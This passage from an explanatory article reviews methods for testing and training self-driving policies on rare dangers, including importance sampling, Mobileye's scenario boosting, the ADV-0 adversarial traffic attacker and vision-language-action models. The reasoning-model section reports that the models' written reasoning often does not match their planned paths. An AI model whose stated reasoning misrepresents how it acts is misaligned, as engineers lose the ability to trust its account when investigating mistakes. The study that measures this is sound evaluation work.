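In seven of O'Kelly and colleagues' eight comparisons, importance sampling gave a lower estimate of the danger than ordinary sampling. The comparisons are not independent, because they cover only two policies at four danger thresholds each, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. Still, importance sampling would tend to underestimate the danger if the altered traffic seldom reached some of the dangerous situations. The search also depended on how the researchers measured danger. They calculated time to collision from the centre of the car, which makes a sideswipe look worse than a rear-end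 crash, and the search produced many sideswipes.

### Dense reinforcement learning and near misses

In 2023, Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan introduced dense reinforcement learning, which trains the surrounding traffic to test a car efficiently. The other cars drive normally most of the time, but a neural network controls when one of them should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and with what probability. Most moments of a simulated drive are uneventful and don't help train this network, so the method removes them from the training data and joins the critical moments together. The network gets the most reward for traffic that gives a precise crash rate after the results are weighted to correct for the added dangerous moves.

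On a simulated two-lane highway, the altered traffic raised the crash rate from about 1.6 per ten million runs to 3.2 per thousand. The weighted estimate reached the target precision after about 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. The group then drove a real car among virtual ones on two test tracks. These tests needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. The study covered various road layouts, but the only dangers it included were the movements of other vehicles, not weather, roadworks or objects in the road.

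Developers can use such crashes to train a policy as well as test it, but as the policy improves, it crashes less often and provides fewer crashes to learn from. Near misses are more plentiful. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), simulation data that better combined near misses with failures improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 per cent in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility. If that means a tenth as many failures, the gain is large, but it was measured on the kinds of danger that the facility can stage.

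If engineers keep the weights during training, rare scenes still count for as little as before, and concentration only reduces the noise, which is the benefit that Liu and Feng analysed. Without the weights, the policy trains on data in which the car ahead brakes hard half the time, and it may become too timid for normal traffic. SimLingo had a similar problem after the *RoG-DAgger* retraining, when it became worse at ignoring harmless changes.

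### Optimising for the worst scenario

Mobileye's scenario boosting gives up the overall average on purpose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training the policy on whichever named scenario it currently handles worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{s\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a scenario described in words, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, and $G(s)$ supplies variations of it. The loss $\ell$ measures the error of the model $f_\theta$ on one variation. Suppose the average error is 0.3 metres in ordinary traffic, 2 metres near school buses and 10 metres near fallen motorcyclists. Regardless of how often each scenario occurs, training concentrates on the fallen motorcyclists until that error falls to 2 metres, then has to reduce both that error and the one near school buses.

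The idea comes from boosting, an older technique that repeatedly retrains a model on the examples it got wrong. In its pure form, boosting focuses on the single worst example, so one mislabelled image can badly distort training. Averaging over many variations of a scenario partly protects against this, since a wrong label on one image is unlikely to recur on all the others.

An AI agent called Meteor chooses the scenarios. It starts from an error on the training data and proposes an explanation, for example that the model misses pedestrians whose legs or head are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of indexed driving with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the model on the results. If the errors there are significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training. Otherwise, it treats the original error as a fluke.

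Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, a simulator the company uses when it has too few recordings. Genario recreates a failure as a synthetic scene and then varies the weather, light, road layout and position of the obstacle.

The loop is sensible, and the retest guards against explanations that merely sound good. But neither post gives failure rates before and after the procedure, so its benefit is unknown. The closest measurement comes from Zheng and colleagues, who improved results on a rare merge by adding examples of it, but they picked that scenario by hand and tested it in open loop.

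The objective also has a weakness that the posts don't discuss. Some errors are unavoidable, as when a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right. If such a scenario has an average error of 3 metres that no training can reduce, the maximum never falls below 3 metres, so reducing the school-bus error from 2 metres to half a metre doesn't change the objective. Engineers would have to subtract the unavoidable error or stop working on a scenario once its error stops falling.

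### Opponents that look for weaknesses

A trained opponent can find some weaknesses without anyone describing them first. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a game between a driving policy and an attacker that controls other traffic. It starts from scenes in Waymo's public motion dataset. A pretrained traffic model proposes several paths for another road user, and ADV-0 estimates the total reward $\hat J_k$ that the policy would earn against each path $k$. It then picks a path with probability

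$$\Pr(k)=\frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J_j/\tau}} ,$$

so paths that hurt the policy more are likelier. With a small $\tau$, it nearly always picks the worst one. The traffic model then learns to propose more harmful paths, with a penalty for straying too far from normal traffic, and the policy trains against the new attacker. The reward covers progress and comfort as well as crashes, so the attacker can also find ways to leave the car stranded at a junction.

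The researchers tested the policies in a simulator against five kinds of traffic, including attackers generated by other methods. Averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for policies trained on replayed recordings. In the replayed traffic alone, they crashed in 15.9 per cent of runs, compared with 20.9 per cent. In dangerous or unusual scenes from real recordings, with other traffic able to react, their shortest time to collision averaged 1.0 seconds, compared with 0.6. Further training with ADV-0 also reduced crashes by 26 and 23 per cent for two planners that had learned from recordings.

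Training against the attacker that caused the most crashes did not produce the safest policies. A hand-designed attacker made reinforcement-learning policies crash in 70 per cent of runs, while ADV-0's attacker made them crash in 41 per cent. Yet policies trained against the hand-designed attacker later crashed in 28.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 24 per cent for policies trained with ADV-0. The researchers saw a similar effect when they set $\tau$ close to zero, and suspect a very aggressive attacker overwhelms the policy early in training.

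They also prove a lower bound on how the policy will do in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}.$$

$J_{\text{adv}}$ is the policy's expected reward against the attacker, $V_{\max}$ is the largest expected reward from any situation, $D$ is the average distance between the attacker's traffic and the normal traffic model, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. With the common choice $\gamma=0.99$ and a $D$ of only 0.01, the bound subtracts 14 times $V_{\max}$, which makes it useless as a guarantee. The bound also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model. The test results are much better evidence than the theorem.

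With a crash rate of 16 per cent in replayed traffic, these research policies are still far from the standard of a commercial robotaxi. ADV-0 also uses no camera images, and its attacker can only move road users along paths. It could generate an unusually dangerous cut-in, but not a construction worker holding a stop sign.

Self-play trains a driving policy without recordings of human driving. Copies of the policy drive the cars in a simulator and learn from rewards as they meet one another. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a policy trained entirely this way. Gaps in recorded data no longer matter, and unusual encounters between cars can arise in large numbers without anyone listing them. However, the simulator limits what the policy can learn. If it contains no school buses, the policy won't learn to stop for them. The copies may also settle on habits that human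 drivers don't share.

### Turning dashcam video into training data

Dashcams have often already recorded rare events, but only from a single camera, and many driving policies expect several. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in the missing views. It estimates the car's path from the front video, and a video-generation network then produces what side and rear cameras would plausibly have recorded. The event in front of the car is real, an advantage over a fully synthetic scene. But the network has to invent much of the side and rear views, so it cannot recover a hazard beside the car that the dashcam never filmed.

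They used such data to train Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia model that takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and produces a path. The model then drove through reconstructions of rare events, in closed loop:

| Further training data | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| With rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
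| With rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| With generated views, Waymo's rare events added | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated views were nearly as useful as real ones. But randomly chosen drives alone account for about 85 per cent of the rise in score from 0.534 to 0.748. Anyone comparing only the original and final models would credit the rare events with an improvement that came mostly from ordinary data.

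Training on the rare events may still have eliminated the last collisions, but the evidence is weak. The test set has 53 events, but the collision rates match fractions such as 10 in 17 and 2 in 18, which suggests that they were calculated from fewer cases. If the true collision rate were 11 per cent, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing no collisions in 18 independent cases.

Adding rare events from Waymo's public dataset improved the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but lowered the score at complex junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in content between the two datasets. The Nvidia data had 671 examples of cones, closures or similar cues overriding the lane markings and 62 of a person directing traffic, while the Waymo data had 52 and 0. Engineers who ask for more clips of "complex junctions" may therefore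 get thousands that don't show anyone directing traffic.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Developers can start from a model that has already learned a great deal from images and text outside driving, instead of collecting every rare case. Such a model might recognise an overturned lorry and infer that it should stop, even if no driving log contains one. Models built this way for driving are called vision-language-action models, and Alpamayo is one of them.

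Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested the idea on KITScenes LongTail, a set of a thousand real scenes that they recorded over two years. The scenes include accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A planned path scores 10 if it resembles the expert's, 7 if its speed is wrong, 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the navigation instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it leads to a crash. The first three categories lose up to two points for jerky or winding driving. None of the models had trained on these scenes:

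| Model | Writes out reasoning | Average score | Average distance from expert's path | Scenes in which the path matched every stated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 17.7 m | – |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.9 m | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.0 m | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.1 m | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.7 m | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.3 m | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.5 m | 14% |

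Three of the four reasoning models did better than every standard model, but the fourth, AutoVLA, did worse than two of the standard models. The best average score is only a little above the score for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction.

The last column shows how often the models' planned paths matched the actions they had written. For example, a model might write that the right side of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer left, but then plan to go straight on at the same speed. The measure is strict because the path has to match all four of the steering and acceleration actions in the text. Alpamayo 2's paths matched 56 per cent of the individual actions. If matches were independent, all four would match in about 10 per cent of scenes.

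Wagner and colleagues then discarded the planned paths and used a simple model of a car's motion to turn the written actions into paths. This raised the scores of eight of the ten reasoning models they tested, which also included general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. The written actions of those eight were apparently better than their planned paths. The two Alpamayo models scored about 0.4 points lower.

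Another experiment stopped Alpamayo's path decoder from using the written reasoning. The score for Alpamayo 2 went from 5.06 to 5.10, and for Alpamayo 1.5 from 4.69 to 4.81. Making the text random enough to be nonsense harmed the paths only moderately. So the written reasoning does not explain why Alpamayo leads on rare scenes. Its training may be the better explanation, since the models in the table differ in size and data as well as in whether they reason. The written reasoning also may not show an engineer investigating a mistake how the model chose its path.

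This was an open-loop test. On a separate set of simulated drives, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score. That is better than the correlation for distance error, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. In the closed-loop tests by Liu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 61 per cent before any further training, slightly worse than R1. Its broad knowledge evidently did not make up for a lack of training in controlling the car in such scenes.

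### Situations that nobody names

All these methods cover only what some person or model has thought to include. Importance sampling can make hard braking more frequent only if the simulator has a setting for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that their agent can name. If Meteor has no concept for what a group of failures has in common, it may treat each one as an isolated error.

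Mobileye says that Meteor doesn't pursue "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so rare that they are practically unrepeatable. That is reasonable, since nobody can collect variations of an event that will never recur. But such an event is hard to recognise from one example. The badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix could have seemed like one until a second Waymo car hit it.

Suppose a list of scenarios covers a share $c$ of all the failures a car would have on the road, and training removes a share $g$ of the failures on the list. If the training has no effect on other failures, the share that remains is

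$$1-cg .$$

If the list covers 80 per cent of failures and training removes 90 per cent of those, 28 per cent of all failures remain. A test built from the same list would show a 90 per cent reduction, but the reduction on the road would be 72 per cent. Even perfect training on the list would leave 20 per cent of failures, so at some point the company gains more by extending the list than by training harder on it.

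Supporters of large pretrained models reply that broader knowledge helps developers list more rare cases. A model that has learned from huge numbers of images and texts can describe an aeroplane on the road, one of Mobileye's examples, and a generator can then produce variations of it. This is a good reason to use such models to search for failures. There is less evidence that the same knowledge makes a model drive well in a scene nobody listed. The Alpamayo models did better than the standard models on KITScenes, but their scores were still low. SimLingo was also pretrained on images and text, but it still did worse on the altered routes of Fail2Drive.

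Training can also help with situations outside the list, in which case the formula is too pessimistic. ADV-0's policies crashed less often against attackers they had never trained with, and SimLingo learned to stop for fully blocked roads by practicing how to avoid other mistakes. Alpamayo R1 got most of its improvement on rare events from randomly chosen drives. A company can estimate how much its list leaves out by keeping a dated copy and checking whether that copy contains each situation in which a car later fails on the road. The share of failures it contains is an estimate of $c$.
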